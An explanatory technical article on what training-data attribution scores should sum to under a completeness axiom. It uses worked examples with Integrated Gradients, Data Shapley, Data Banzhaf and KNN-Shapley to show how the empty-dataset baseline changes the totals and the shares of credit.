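# What training-example attributions should sum to under a completeness axiom

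## Why completeness needs a baseline, and why a training set lacks an obvious one

Attribution methods in machine learning divide the credit for a model's behaviour among the things that went into it. Feature attribution gives a number to each part of a single input, such as each pixel of an image or each word of a question. Training data attribution gives a number to each example the model learned from, and people use these numbers to find mislabelled examples, debug wrong predictions and put a value on data. *TRAK* (Park, Georgiev et al., 2023) defines a data attribution method as a function that takes a training set and an example of interest and returns a real number for each training example. This number, the attribution score, represents the training example's importance to the model's output.

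A completeness axiom requires attribution scores to add up to a stated total, usually the model's output minus its output in a reference state, called the baseline. Lelièvre and Chen note in *Integrated Gradient Correlation* (2024) that the same property is called efficiency in the theory of sharing costs and gains. For pixels and words, choosing a baseline input fixes the total. For training examples, the natural baseline would be a model that has seen no data, but such a model often has no output to subtract.

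### Integrated Gradients, where the axiom works

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, proposed a feature attribution method called Integrated Gradients. It needs a model f, an input x and a baseline input x′ of the same shape, for instance a black image. The method moves from x′ to x along a straight line, measures at every point how steeply f rises with feature i, averages those slopes and multiplies the average by the distance that feature i has travelled:

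score of feature i = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Here α runs from 0 at the baseline x′ to 1 at the input x. Each feature's score is its average slope along the line times its change from x′ to x. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, the scores sum to the total change in f, which is f(x) − f(x′).

An example from the same paper uses f(x₁, x₂) = min(x₁, x₂), the input (1, 3) and the baseline (0, 0). Every point on the line has the form (α, 3α), so the first coordinate is the smaller one and f equals α. The slope is 1 in the first feature and 0 in the second, so the scores are 1 × 1 = 1 and 3 × 0 = 0. Their sum matches f(1, 3) − f(0, 0) = 1. If the baseline moves to (0.5, 0.5) while the function and input stay the same, the scores become 0.5 and 0, and the total drops to 0.5.

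Completeness determines what the attributions sum to, but not how that sum is divided among the features. The Shapley–Shubik method, which comes from the economics of cost sharing, switches the features from baseline to input one at a time and averages each feature's effect over all orders. In the min example, whichever feature switches second gets the full rise from 0 to 1, so each feature ends up with ½. These attributions also sum to 1, and Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference between this answer and that of Integrated Gradients "somewhat subjective". Several theorems single out Integrated Gradients, but *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that each of them fixes the class of methods and the path in advance.

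The completeness axiom gives attribution scores a unit. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) credits completeness with grounding the size and sign of the scores, and *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) describes each score as a portion of the change in the function's value. In a chemistry application, Sundararajan and colleagues report that pairs of bonded atoms contributed 46% of the prediction score for one molecule and all other pairs contributed −3%. Such percentages make sense only if the scores add up to the total. The axiom also provides a check on the numerical approximation of the integral, which typically uses 20 to 300 steps. If the sum of the scores is far from f(x) − f(x′), the approximation needs more steps.

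### Why the axiom fails without a baseline

For many networks there is a baseline at which the output is close to zero, and then the scores appear to divide f(x) itself. So why not drop the baseline and require the scores to sum to f(x) in every case? Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, prove that no method can do this if it also satisfies sensitivity, the requirement that a feature which never affects the output gets a score of zero. The proof is very short:

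- Let f be a constant function that returns, say, 5 for every input.
- No feature affects the output, so by sensitivity every score is zero, and so is the sum.
- Completeness without a baseline requires the sum to be 5, which is a contradiction.

With a baseline the contradiction goes away, since f(x) − f(x′) = 5 − 5 = 0.

The 5 belongs to no feature, so a method can subtract it with a baseline or give it a separate entry. *Hidden Conflicts in Neural Networks and Their Implications for Explainability* (2023) defines completeness for both cases. Attributions sum to the difference in outputs when the method uses a reference input, and to the output itself when it does not. The paper's attribution method, CAFE, includes a separate bias score in the sum, which can account for a constant. Sensitivity rules out only the option of spreading the 5 over the features. Taimeskhanov and Garreau regard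 both completeness and sensitivity as too restrictive and keep only linearity from the usual list of axioms.

Almost the same argument applies to training data. If a learning algorithm ignores its data and always returns a model that predicts 5, no training example affects the prediction, so every example should score zero. The total is then zero only if the reference state also outputs 5. A total for training examples therefore has to subtract, or record separately, whatever the learning algorithm would have produced anyway, which is hard to specify.

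### What "no data" could mean

In feature attribution, the baseline is easy to evaluate because f accepts x′ like any other input. For example, a network can run on a black image and return a number. With training examples, the dataset varies, and the function to evaluate is the whole training procedure. *Data Shapley in One Training Run* (2024) gives the conventional form of the utility function as U(S) = Perf(A(S)), where the learning algorithm A turns a subset S of the training data into a model and Perf measures how well that model performs. With one example removed from a thousand, A still has 999 to fit, but it has nothing to fit when all of them are removed. Calculating the total still requires a number for U(empty), the empty-set value.

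Formally, A is usually a minimiser. Park and colleagues define the trained parameters as those that minimise the sum of the losses on the examples in S. If S is empty, the sum is zero whatever the parameters are, so every possible model minimises it and the definition does not determine which one A returns. Perf then has no particular model to evaluate, and U(empty) is undefined.

A neural network learns by repeated small updates from random starting parameters. Without examples there are no updates, so A(empty) is the network at initialisation. Its output depends on the random seed, so two training runs that start from different seeds but end in the same model can have different totals. Averaging over seeds would give a single number. Lelièvre and Chen use a similar average when attributing outputs to input features, in models that take brain activity as input, because resting brain activity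 is rarely flat at zero. They draw many baselines at random from the dataset, and the total becomes f(x) minus the mean output over those baselines.

An untrained network also only partly fits the advice of Sundararajan and colleagues, who recommend a baseline that carries no signal and has an output near zero. Its random parameters carry no signal from the training data, but its output can be well away from zero. For example, a classifier that spreads its probability evenly over ten equally common classes is right about 10% of the time and has a cross-entropy loss of ln 10, about 2.3.

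The remaining option is to bypass A and set U(empty) by convention, normally to zero. *A Note on "Efficient Task-Specific Data Valuation for Nearest Neighbor Algorithms"* (2023) includes the empty set among the subsets of the training data, then states the goal as dividing up the utility of the entire dataset, without subtracting U(empty). Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2022) write the efficiency axiom the same way in *Probably Approximate Shapley Fairness with Applications in Machine Learning*. For the Shapley value, which averages a player's marginal contribution over all orders of joining, that formula is correct only when U(empty) = 0. The convention is harmless in a game, because a coalition with no members earns nothing. In machine learning, whether it is harmless depends on the scale of U. A model with zero accuracy is always wrong, while one with zero loss is perfect. For the algorithm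 that always predicts 5, the convention attributes the full 5 to the data.

A nonempty dataset can also serve as the baseline. *Integrated Influence* (Yang, Gu and Sun, 2025) criticizes many data attribution methods for having no baseline and proposes a dataset with the same inputs but different labels. The learning algorithm can train on this dataset as it would on any other, but someone has to choose the labels.

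### Two labels and one number

A very small model illustrates the differences. The training set has two observations, with labels 2 and 4 and no input features. The model has one parameter, w, and always predicts w. The loss on an observation is ½(w − label)², and the test label is 3.

Training on both labels minimises ½(w − 2)² + ½(w − 4)². The derivative is (w − 2) + (w − 4), which is zero at w = 3, the average of the labels. Training on 2 alone gives w = 2, and training on 4 alone gives w = 4. The test loss is 0 for the model trained on both labels and ½ for each model trained on one. With no labels, the average is zero divided by zero, so it doesn't define w.

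The total of the scores still depends on which output we explain and which reference state we compare it with. The output could be the prediction w, the test loss, or an accuracy (here, 1 if w lies within half a unit of the test label and 0 otherwise). The table gives the output with both labels minus the output in the reference state, assuming that training ends at w = 3 wherever it starts.

| Reference state | Prediction | Test loss | Accuracy |
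|---|---|---|---|
| Minimiser of the loss on no labels | undefined | undefined | undefined |
| Starting value w = 0 | 3 − 0 = 3 | 0 − 4.5 = −4.5 | 1 − 0 = 1 |
| Starting value w = 3 | 3 − 3 = 0 | 0 − 0 = 0 | 1 − 1 = 0 |
| Starting value w = 10 | 3 − 10 = −7 | 0 − 24.5 = −24.5 | 1 − 0 = 1 |
| Output of zero by convention | 3 − 0 = 3 | 0 − 0 = 0 | 1 − 0 = 1 |

The trained model is the same in every row. A start at w = 0 and a conventional zero are easy to confuse because they give the same total for the prediction. Their totals for the loss differ by 4.5, because a model that predicts 0 does not have a loss of 0. A start at w = 3 happens to match the trained model already, so the total to divide between the two labels is zero.

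Published methods make these two choices in different ways. Data Shapley scores sum to performance with all the data minus performance with none. TracIn uses the test loss before training minus the loss after it, and In-Run Data Shapley divides up the loss change from each update. Datamodels fit weights and an intercept. Influence function scores sum to zero for a fully trained model. Integrated Influence scores sum to the gap between the real dataset and a relabelled one, and representer method scores sum to the prediction.

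### Whether influence has to add up at all

Not everyone accepts that scores should sum to a set total. *Influence-Directed Explanations for Deep Convolutional Networks* (Leino, Sen and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes attribution, the amount of an output that belongs to a particular neuron or input, from influence, the sensitivity of the output to it. The paper measures influence as an average slope, and under one of its axioms, an input's influence in a linear model is its coefficient. For f = 2x₁ + 3x₂ at the input (4, 5), the influences are 2 and 3, which sum to 5, while the output is 23. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of (0, 0) gives 8 and 15, which sum to 23. Both pairs are correct, since the first measures influence and the second measures attribution.

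Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan had objected that influence measures lead to unintuitive results in some cases. Leino and colleagues replied that this objection depends on assuming completeness, which they found "difficult to get behind". They saw no reason why a measure of sensitivity should satisfy the axiom, and added that it does not always hold even for attribution. They pointed to the game theorist Philip Straffin's analysis of two indices of voting power, one complete and one not, which showed that the appropriate index depends on how statistically independent the inputs are.

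Their point holds in the two-observation example. Removing the label 4 lowers the prediction from 3 to 2, and removing the label 2 raises it from 3 to 4. A leave-one-out score is the output with an example minus the output without it, so the scores are +1 for the label 4 and −1 for the label 2. These scores are accurate and require no empty dataset, but they sum to 0 rather than to the prediction of 3. Zhou and colleagues also leave efficiency off their list of fairness axioms because they consider it unsuited to machine learning and hard to verify there.

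This is a good reason not to reject a method merely because its scores don't sum to a particular total, but a weaker reason to ignore the total, because people add the scores up anyway. Park and colleagues observe that the vast majority of data attribution methods are additive, meaning that a group's importance is the sum of its examples' scores. They test methods by using these sums to predict the outputs of models retrained on subsets of the training set. The sum for the whole training set is the total, and the sum for an empty set is zero, whatever an untrained model would have predicted.

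## Data Shapley: performance with all the data minus performance with none

Data Shapley treats training examples as players in a cooperative game and the trained model's performance as their joint payoff. Ghorbani and Zou (2019), in *What is your data worth?*, applied it mainly to finding helpful and harmful examples. Jia, Dao and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Efficient Data Valuation Based on the Shapley Value*, wanted to divide revenue among the people who supply the data. Both groups assign each example its Shapley value. For any utility function U, the exact Shapley values of the examples in the training set D sum to U(D) − U(empty).

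### The formula and the proof of its total

An example's contribution depends on what else the model has learned from. A photograph of a dog is worth more to a model that has seen no dogs than to one that has seen thousands. The Shapley value therefore averages an example's marginal contribution over every subset that it could join:

score of example i = (1/n) × Σ [U(S ∪ {i}) − U(S)] / (n − 1 choose |S|)

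The sum runs over all subsets S of the other n − 1 examples, where |S| is the number of examples in S and (n − 1 choose |S|) is the number of subsets of that size. The formula averages the gain within each size, then averages the results over the n sizes from 0 to n − 1, giving each size equal weight.

Jia and colleagues also give an equivalent form that is easier to work with. In this form, the examples arrive one at a time, and an example's Shapley value is the gain in utility when it arrives, averaged over all n! possible orders.

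This version gives a short proof of the total. Fix any order, and let S₀ be the empty set, S₁ the set after one arrival, and so on up to Sₙ = D. The gains along this order are:

[U(S₁) − U(S₀)] + [U(S₂) − U(S₁)] + … + [U(Sₙ) − U(Sₙ₋₁)] = U(D) − U(empty)

Every intermediate utility appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the sum telescopes to the final utility minus the first. The gains have the same sum in every order, so their averages over all orders also add up to that sum.

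Many papers leave out the subtraction. *Beta Shapley* (Kwon and Zou, 2021) and *Data Banzhaf* (Wang and Jia, 2022) write the efficiency axiom with U(D) alone as the total. They follow the game theory convention that the empty set has value zero, which the Harvard lecture notes *Feature Attribution* (Acharya and de Raaij, 2026) include in the definition of a game. *From Points to Coalitions* (Xiao, Dou and colleagues, 2025) keeps the subtraction and calls the axiom "Efficiency (Completeness)". Its algorithm computes U(D) − U(empty) before dividing value among groups of examples.

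Jia and colleagues assume that U(empty) = 0 "without loss of generality". This is harmless if it means subtracting U(empty) from the utility of every subset. The gains stay the same, so the scores do too, and they still sum to the original U(D) minus the original U(empty). But it is easy to set only the empty set's utility to zero and keep the raw accuracy for all the other subsets. That changes the gain of whichever example arrives first, and therefore the scores.

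Kwon and Zou's definitions show how U(D) can be confused with U(D) − U(empty). They set U(empty) to the performance of the best constant predictor, a model that gives the same answer to every input. With ten equally common classes, the Shapley values then sum to U(D) − 0.1, but their axiom as written requires U(D). The two totals are equal for utilities that give the best constant predictor a zero, such as R², which compares a regression model with a constant prediction of the mean.

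### The axiom that Ghorbani and Zou left out

Ghorbani and Zou do not list efficiency among their conditions. They require three things of a data value:

- An example that never changes performance scores zero.
- Two examples that have the same effect on every subset get the same score.
- If the utility is a sum of two utilities, each example's score is the sum of its two separate scores.

They then state that any method with these properties must follow the Shapley formula up to a constant factor, and that leave-one-out scores lack the properties. The claim about leave-one-out is wrong, because it meets all three conditions without following the Shapley formula. An example that never changes performance scores zero, since removing it from the full dataset has no effect. Two examples with the same effect on every subset get equal scores, because removing either one leaves an equally good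 model. Each score is a difference in performance, so when two utilities are added, their scores add too.

Leave-one-out values need not sum to the total performance gain, U(D) − U(empty). Shapley's theorem requires this property, called efficiency, as a fourth axiom. Without it, the other three axioms allow a large family of methods called semivalues, which average marginal contributions with weights that can differ from Shapley's. Kwon and Zou prove that two semivalues with the same sum for every utility function are the same method, so the Shapley value is the only semivalue that always sums to U(D) − U(empty). In feature attribution, by contrast, Integrated Gradients and the Shapley–Shubik method share a total but divide it differently.

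The total also depends on the constant factor. Ghorbani and Zou write the formula with an arbitrary constant C in place of 1/n, so their scores sum to nC × (U(D) − U(empty)). Averaging over orders corresponds to C = 1/n, although their appendix gives C = 1/n!.

### What the original algorithms do with the empty set

Ghorbani and Zou's main algorithm starts every random order from U(empty), the performance of the model that the learning algorithm returns when it trains on no data. They don't specify what this model is. They do specify the starting point for Gradient Shapley, an approximation for neural networks that needs less compute. It draws random parameters, measures their performance, then takes one gradient step on each example in a random order and records how performance changes after each step. The changes telescope here too, so the scores sum to the average performance after one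 pass through the data minus the average performance of the random parameters.

The two algorithms can have different totals because they can differ in measured performance both with all the data and with none, since one pass rarely trains a model completely. Their scores don't always agree closely. Ghorbani and Zou report a correlation of 0.62 between the two sets of scores on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing images, and 0.57 on a dataset of flowers.

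Implementing the main algorithm requires choosing a performance score for the empty training set. *Equitable Valuation of Data Using Shapley Values (PyTorch Implementation)* (San Joaquin, 2021) is an independent implementation that does not yet retrain the model. It uses the share of test labels that belong to the most common class, which is the accuracy of a classifier that always guesses that class. But picking the class requires the test labels, so the model that stands for no training data already contains some information about the test set.

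Jia and colleagues proposed an algorithm called group testing that never evaluates the empty set. It evaluates random subsets of 1 to n − 1 examples and uses them to estimate the difference between every two scores. The differences alone can't determine the scores, because adding the same number to every score leaves the differences unchanged, so the algorithm also requires the scores to sum to U(D). If U is raw accuracy, this implicitly sets U(empty) = 0.

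Wang and Jia (2023) later revised the algorithm in *A Note on "Towards Efficient Data Valuation Based on the Shapley Value"* by adding a dummy example that never affects performance. The dummy's Shapley value is zero, so the algorithm can use the estimated difference between a real example and the dummy as the real example's score, without imposing a total. The revised algorithm can also draw a subset containing only the dummy, and that subset's utility is U(empty). It therefore estimates values that sum to U(D) − U(empty), while the original algorithm's scores sum to U(D).

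With 1,000 examples, ten equally common classes and an empty model that is 10% accurate, the two versions differ by 0.1/1000 = 0.0001 per example. If the full model is 90% accurate, that difference is one ninth of the average score under the original version, 0.0009.

### Raising the empty-set value by d lowers every score by d/n

In any order, U(empty) affects only the gain of the example that comes first, which is U({i}) − U(empty) for example i. Each example comes first in 1/n of the orders. If U(empty) rises by d, each example's gain falls by d in those orders and stays the same in the rest, so its average gain falls by d/n. The total over all n examples therefore falls by d.

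Changing U(empty) shifts every score by the same amount, so the ranking and the gaps between scores don't depend on it. If we only want to find the ten worst examples, we can pick any number for U(empty). But that choice can change the scores' signs and their percentages of the total.

Suppose that ten hospitals contribute data to a classifier with two equally common classes and that its accuracy is 90%. With U(empty) = 0, let hospital A's score be 0.12, hospital B's 0.06 and hospital C's 0.04. If the empty model guesses and is right half the time, d is 0.5 and every score drops by 0.05:

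| | Score with U(empty) = 0 | Share of total | Score with U(empty) = 0.5 | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | 0.12 | 13.3% | 0.07 | 17.5% |
| Hospital B | 0.06 | 6.7% | 0.01 | 2.5% |
| Hospital C | 0.04 | 4.4% | −0.01 | −2.5% |
| All ten | 0.90 | 100% | 0.40 | 100% |

Hospital A now earns seven times as much as hospital B instead of twice as much, and hospital C appears to harm the model. The data and the trained models are the same in both cases.

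The score assigned to the empty set affects each value most when there are few players. Ghorbani and Zou valued 22 British health centres as sources of data for predicting colon cancer, and the Nottingham centre had a clearly negative value. Their prediction tasks have equal numbers of healthy and diagnosed patients, so guessing gives an accuracy of 50%. Using 0 instead of 0.5 for the empty set would raise every centre's value by 0.5/22, or about 0.023, which could make a slightly negative value positive.

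Their explanation for Nottingham also draws on the patients' ages. In the general population, older people are more likely to have colon cancer, and age was the strongest predictor. Among the Nottingham patients, however, age did not differ significantly between healthy and diagnosed people (p = 0.14). That is a reason to look at the centre's data whether its value is positive or negative.

### The two labels under Data Shapley

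The two-observation example has training labels 2 and 4 and test label 3. If U is the negative of the test loss, so that higher is better, then U is −½ after training on either label alone and 0 after training on both.

If the empty model is w = 0, U(empty) = −4.5. Adding the label 2 first raises U from −4.5 to −0.5, a gain of 4. Then adding the label 4 raises U to 0, a gain of 0.5. In the opposite order, the gains swap. Each label's average gain is (4 + 0.5)/2 = 2.25, and the two averages sum to 4.5.

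| Empty model | U(empty) | Gain if first | Gain if second | Score of each label | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| w = 0 | −4.5 | 4 | 0.5 | 2.25 | 4.5 |
| w = 3 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| w = 10 | −24.5 | 24 | 0.5 | 12.25 | 24.5 |
| none, U(empty) set to 0 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

Setting U(empty) to 0 treats having no model as having a perfect one, so it gives the same result as starting at w = 3. Each label then lowers U if it is added first and restores U to 0 if it is added second. Kwon and Zou's best constant predictor produces the same zeros, because our model can only predict constants and the best constant for a test label of 3 is 3.

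The two labels tie in this table because they are equally far from 3. If U is the prediction itself, their scores differ, and we can see what the empty-set value changes:

| Empty model | Score of label 2 | Score of label 4 | Total | Share of label 2 | Share of label 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| w = 0 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 3 | 17% | 83% |
| w = 3 | −1 | 1 | 0 | undefined | undefined |
| w = 10 | −4.5 | −2.5 | −7 | 64% | 36% |

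The label 4 scores 2 more than the label 2 in every row, but the label 2 raises the prediction in one row and lowers it in the other two. With a start at 10, both scores and the total are negative, so the label 2 has the larger share. With a start at 3, the Shapley values match the leave-one-out scores of −1 and +1.

### Permutation sampling and truncation

For n examples the exact formula requires a model for each of the 2ⁿ subsets. With 20 examples that is already more than a million models. Ghorbani and Zou estimate the scores from a random sample of orders instead:

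1. Put the examples in a random order and record U(empty).
2. Add the examples one by one, retrain after each addition, and record the change in utility as that example's gain.
3. Once the utility is close enough to U(D), stop training and give every remaining example in the order a gain of zero.
4. Repeat with new orders and average each example's gains.

Step 3, the truncation, saves a lot of computation because the thousandth example usually changes performance much less than the tenth, and because a finite test set measures accuracy only roughly. Training stops once performance is within a set tolerance of U(D). Ghorbani and Zou base this tolerance on how much the measured performance varies when they resample the test set.

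If training is deterministic and no order is truncated, the gains in each sampled order sum exactly to U(D) − U(empty). The estimated scores therefore have the right total after a single order, even though each score may still be far from its true value. This means we can't use the total to check whether we have sampled enough orders, whereas with Integrated Gradients a wrong total shows that the integral is poorly approximated.

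With truncation, the gains sum to the last recorded utility minus U(empty). That utility is within the tolerance of U(D), so the total differs from U(D) − U(empty) by less than the tolerance. In the two-observation example, with U as minus the loss, an empty model of w = 0 and a tolerance of 0.6, training stops after one label because the utility is then −0.5, which is within 0.6 of U(D) = 0. Each label gets 4 when it comes first and 0 when it comes second, so each scores 2, and the total is 4 instead of 4.5.

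Truncation can also preserve the total while making the individual scores wrong. Suppose U is the prediction and the empty model is w = 3. The utility then equals U(D) before any label is added, so the algorithm stops immediately and gives both labels 0. The correct scores are −1 and +1, which also sum to 0. This case is extreme, but a high empty-set value starts the algorithm closer to U(D), which makes early stopping more likely.

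Ghorbani and Zou checked the approximation in two ways. On synthetic datasets of 4 to 14 examples, small enough for the exact formula, the correlation between true and estimated scores was between 98.4% and 99.5%. They also cut off every order at a fixed position, regardless of performance. When they kept only the gains from the first 25% of each order, the ranking had a correlation of about 0.8 with the ranking from full orders. Neither check shows whether the scores have the right sum, because adding a constant to every score doesn't change the correlation. With the cut at 25%, the scores sum to the average utility of models trained on a random quarter of the data, minus U(empty).

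### An experiment with a cutoff at zero

Most of Ghorbani and Zou's experiments need only a ranking. In one, they flipped the labels of 600 of the 3,000 training examples for a spam filter and inspected the examples from the lowest score upwards. The mislabelled ones turned up early, and the order would have been the same for any choice of U(empty).

Data Shapley includes an experiment on classifying skin lesions. Medical photographs with expert labels are expensive, so the researchers searched Google Images for seven types of lesion and collected 165 images of each, 1,155 in total. Many of these were likely to be mislabelled, irrelevant or of poor quality. The researchers trained the last layer of Inception-V3, an image classifier already trained on other pictures, and used its accuracy on 400 expert-labelled photographs as the utility. Then they deleted every image with a negative Shapley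 value, weighted the rest in proportion to their values and trained again. Accuracy on a separate set of 400 expert-labelled photographs rose from 29.6% to 37.8%.

Both the deletions and the weights depend on the value chosen for U(empty). A classifier that always names the same lesion is right about one time in seven, so U(empty) could be set to 1/7 instead of 0. If accuracy on the photographs used for valuation was also near 29.6%, that change would lower the average score from about 0.00026 to 0.00013 and push every image that scored between 0 and 0.00012 below the cutoff.

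The improvement of 8.2 percentage points is evidence that the scores carry information about quality, but showing that zero is the right cutoff would require comparing several cutoffs. Deleting a fixed share of the lowest-scoring examples would make the deletions independent of the empty-set value, but the weights would still depend on it.

### The case against a fixed total

Kwon and Zou consider the efficiency axiom "not essential" in machine learning. Multiplying all the scores by 2 doubles their sum but doesn't change their ranking, so the sum is irrelevant for finding bad data. They add that the required total may not be sensible or verifiable in practice. Wang and Jia agree, and note that the utility is usually not an amount of money, so the scores need not add up to it.

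Dropping the axiom makes other weights possible. Kwon and Zou argue against the Shapley value's equal weighting of all subset sizes, because an example's effect on a large dataset is small and hard to distinguish from noise. In simulations with 500 examples, the signal-to-noise ratio of the marginal contributions generally fell as the subsets grew. They also flipped 10% of the labels in datasets of 200 examples. In small subsets, the mislabelled examples contributed clearly less than the clean ones, but in subsets of more than 150 examples, the two groups' contributions overlapped in every dataset.

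Kwon and Zou's method, Beta Shapley, takes its weights from a beta distribution with two parameters, α and β. Beta(1, 1) gives the ordinary Shapley value. With β = 1, a larger α gives more weight to small subsets, including the empty one, so the scores depend more on the baseline. By their formula, the gain over the empty set has weight α/(α + n − 1) when β = 1. For 200 examples, this is 1/200, or 0.005, under the Shapley value and 16/215, or about 0.074, under Beta(16, 1). Raising U(empty) therefore lowers each score about 15 times as much under Beta(16, 1) as under the Shapley value. The ranking doesn't change, because every semivalue gives the empty set the same weight for all examples.

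Wang and Jia study a different source of noise, the randomness in neural network training. Because of chance in, for example, the order of the data, training twice on the same subset can give two different accuracies. A Shapley value depends heavily on a few of these runs. The model trained on example i alone and the model trained on everything except i each have a weight of 1/n in the score of i, so chance variation in a single run can change an example's rank.

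They propose the Banzhaf value, which the lawyer John Banzhaf introduced in the 1960s to measure voting power. It gives every subset the same weight:

Banzhaf score of example i = (1/2ⁿ⁻¹) × Σ [U(S ∪ {i}) − U(S)]

The sum again runs over all subsets of the other examples, of which there are 2ⁿ⁻¹. To compare methods, Wang and Jia treat U as a list of 2ⁿ numbers, one per subset, and measure noise as the length of the change to this list. They take two examples i and j where i is better by at least τ on average at every subset size, and ask how much noise it takes to reverse their order. They call the smallest such amount the safety margin:

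| Method | Safety margin | Margin for n = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | τ | τ |
| Shapley value | less than (n − 1)τ | about 13τ |
| Banzhaf value | 2^(n/2 − 1) × τ | 512τ |

No semivalue has a larger margin than the Banzhaf value. Noise does the most damage when it falls on the subsets with the largest weights, and the Banzhaf value weights all subsets equally. The list of utilities doubles in length with each added example, so if each entry has an error of the same typical size, the length of the total error vector grows like 2^(n/2). The Banzhaf value's exponentially growing margin only matches this rate, and the Shapley value's margin grows more slowly.

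Wang and Jia valued 20 photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset, five of them mislabelled, in five runs that differed only in their random seeds. The average rank correlation between runs was 0.001 for leave-one-out, 0.038 for the Shapley value and 0.856 for the Banzhaf value. Rankings that are nearly uncorrelated between runs are useless, regardless of what the scores sum to.

The results on actual tasks are less one-sided. When Wang and Jia used the scores to decide how often each example should appear in training, Data Banzhaf gave higher accuracy than Data Shapley on 12 of 13 datasets and tied on the other. They also used the scores to find randomly flipped labels, and measured success with the F1 score, which combines the share of flipped labels a method finds with the share of its flagged labels that were in fact flipped. They conclude that Data Banzhaf performs best overall. It beat Data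 Shapley on eight datasets, tied on one and lost on four, in some cases by a lot (on the Wind dataset, Data Banzhaf scored 0.36 and Data Shapley 0.57). Averaged over all 13, Data Shapley has a slightly higher F1 score, 0.35 against 0.33.

### How little the Banzhaf value depends on the baseline

The empty set is one of 2ⁿ⁻¹ subsets to which an example can be added, so its weight in a Banzhaf score is 1/2ⁿ⁻¹. For 20 examples this is about 0.000002, compared with 0.05 in a Shapley value. Raising U(empty) by d lowers each score by d/2ⁿ⁻¹, which is negligible in a dataset of ordinary size. A random subset of 1,000 examples almost always contains between 450 and 550 of them, so the Banzhaf value essentially measures what an example adds to half the dataset. This makes it a good way to avoid relying on the empty model. The score is also a regression coefficient, which connects it to datamodels.

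The price is that there is no fixed total. Collecting the terms for each subset gives the sum of the Banzhaf scores:

sum = (1/2ⁿ⁻¹) × Σ (2|S| − n) × U(S)

This time S runs over all subsets of D. Subsets with more than half the examples count positively, and those with fewer than half count negatively. The sum depends on the utility of nearly every subset, so we can't work it out from U(D) and U(empty) alone. With two examples, though, subsets of size 1 drop out and the sum equals U(D) − U(empty). The Banzhaf and Shapley values are then the same, so the numbers for labels 2 and 4 hold for both.

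With three examples, Banzhaf scores and Shapley values can have different sums. Suppose a model has an accuracy of 1 if it trains on at least two of the three examples and 0 otherwise. Each example makes a difference to two of the four subsets it can join, so each Banzhaf score is ½ and the sum is 1.5, although the whole dataset raises accuracy by only 1. Now suppose the three examples are identical copies and any one of them is enough for an accuracy of 1. Each copy makes a difference only to the empty set, so each Banzhaf score is ¼ and the sum is 0.75. With ten copies, the sum is 10/512, or about 0.02. The Shapley values sum to 1 in all these cases.

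### When the total is an amount of money

If ten copies together receive only 2% of the value they produce, that is a serious problem for someone who has to pay the owners, though not for someone who wants to clean a dataset. Jia and colleagues were working with one of the largest hospitals in the United States to build a data market where patients submit part of their medical records and analysts pay to train models on them. If an analyst pays $1,000, the full amount has to be distributed. Scores that sum to 0.02 would distribute only $20, and scores that sum to 1.5 would require $1,500. Jia and colleagues call the efficiency axiom group rationality, because a rational group would expect to share out everything it earns.

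Rescaling the Banzhaf scores makes them add up to a single payment, but it breaks additivity. Suppose two buyers pay $300 each. The first buyer's model works if and only if it has Ann's data, and the second buyer's model works with data from any two of Ann, Ben and Cara. The Banzhaf scores are 1, 0 and 0 for the first model and ½ each for the second. If we rescale the scores for each payment separately, Ann gets $300 + $100 = $400, and Ben and Cara get $100 each. If we add the scores first, they are 1.5, 0.5 and 0.5, and rescaling them to $600 gives Ann $360 and the others $120 each. Ann's share depends on the order of these steps, whereas Shapley values give her $400 either way.

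This argument for a fixed total is convincing when there is something to divide, but it doesn't apply to accuracy. Scoring the examples doesn't use up any of a model's 90% accuracy, so no one is denied a share if the scores add up to 60% or 140%. Ghorbani and Zou also mention compensation as a motive, but they don't propose paying people exactly according to their Shapley values, and they see more use for the scores as a source of insight. Negative scores are one obvious obstacle to such payments, since people would be charged for having contributed data.

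The baseline is also easier to choose when the utility is money. If the utility is the price a buyer pays for the data, then U(empty) = 0 because no data means no sale. If the utility is accuracy, and the market only converts the scores into shares of the payment afterwards, the split still depends on the number assigned to the empty set, as with hospitals A and B. A buyer who already has a working model might reasonably pay only for the improvement over it, which would make that model's performance the baseline.

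## Nearest-neighbour, fine-tuned and Bayesian models: when the empty dataset has an output

In the model that predicts a single number w, an empty training set leaves w undefined. Other learning algorithms still produce an output. A nearest-neighbour classifier can guess when it has no neighbours, fine-tuning starts from a model that already works, and a Bayesian model predicts from its prior. The scores then have a definite total, although what it measures differs in each case.

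### Nearest neighbours: from 0 to 1/C

A K-nearest-neighbour (KNN) classifier has no parameters to fit. It stores the training examples, finds the K closest to a new input, and gives each label a probability equal to its share of those K. If three of five neighbours are cats, the probability of "cat" is 60%.

Since no retraining is needed, the exact Shapley values are cheap to compute, as Jia, Dao and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Task-Specific Data Valuation for Nearest Neighbor Algorithms*, showed. Their method is known as KNN-Shapley. For one test example, the utility is

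U(S) = (1/K) × (number of correct labels among the min(K, |S|) nearest examples in S)

where a label is correct if it matches the test label. Let mᵢ be 1 if example i has the correct label and 0 otherwise, and number the n training examples from nearest to farthest. With at least K examples, the farthest one scores mₙ/n, and the rest follow from the outside in:

score of i = score of i+1 + (mᵢ − mᵢ₊₁)/K × min(K, i)/i

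The slowest step is sorting the examples by distance. When there are several test examples, each training example's score is its average over them. Jia and colleagues ran their algorithms on up to 10 million training examples.

The formula gives U(empty) = 0, because a sum over no neighbours is zero. The scores therefore sum to U(D), as the paper claims, but random guessing would have a utility above 0. The formula can also understate the utility of subsets with fewer than K examples, because it always divides by K. With K = 5 and one correctly labelled example, U is 0.2, although a real KNN classifier with only that example would give the right label a probability of 1.

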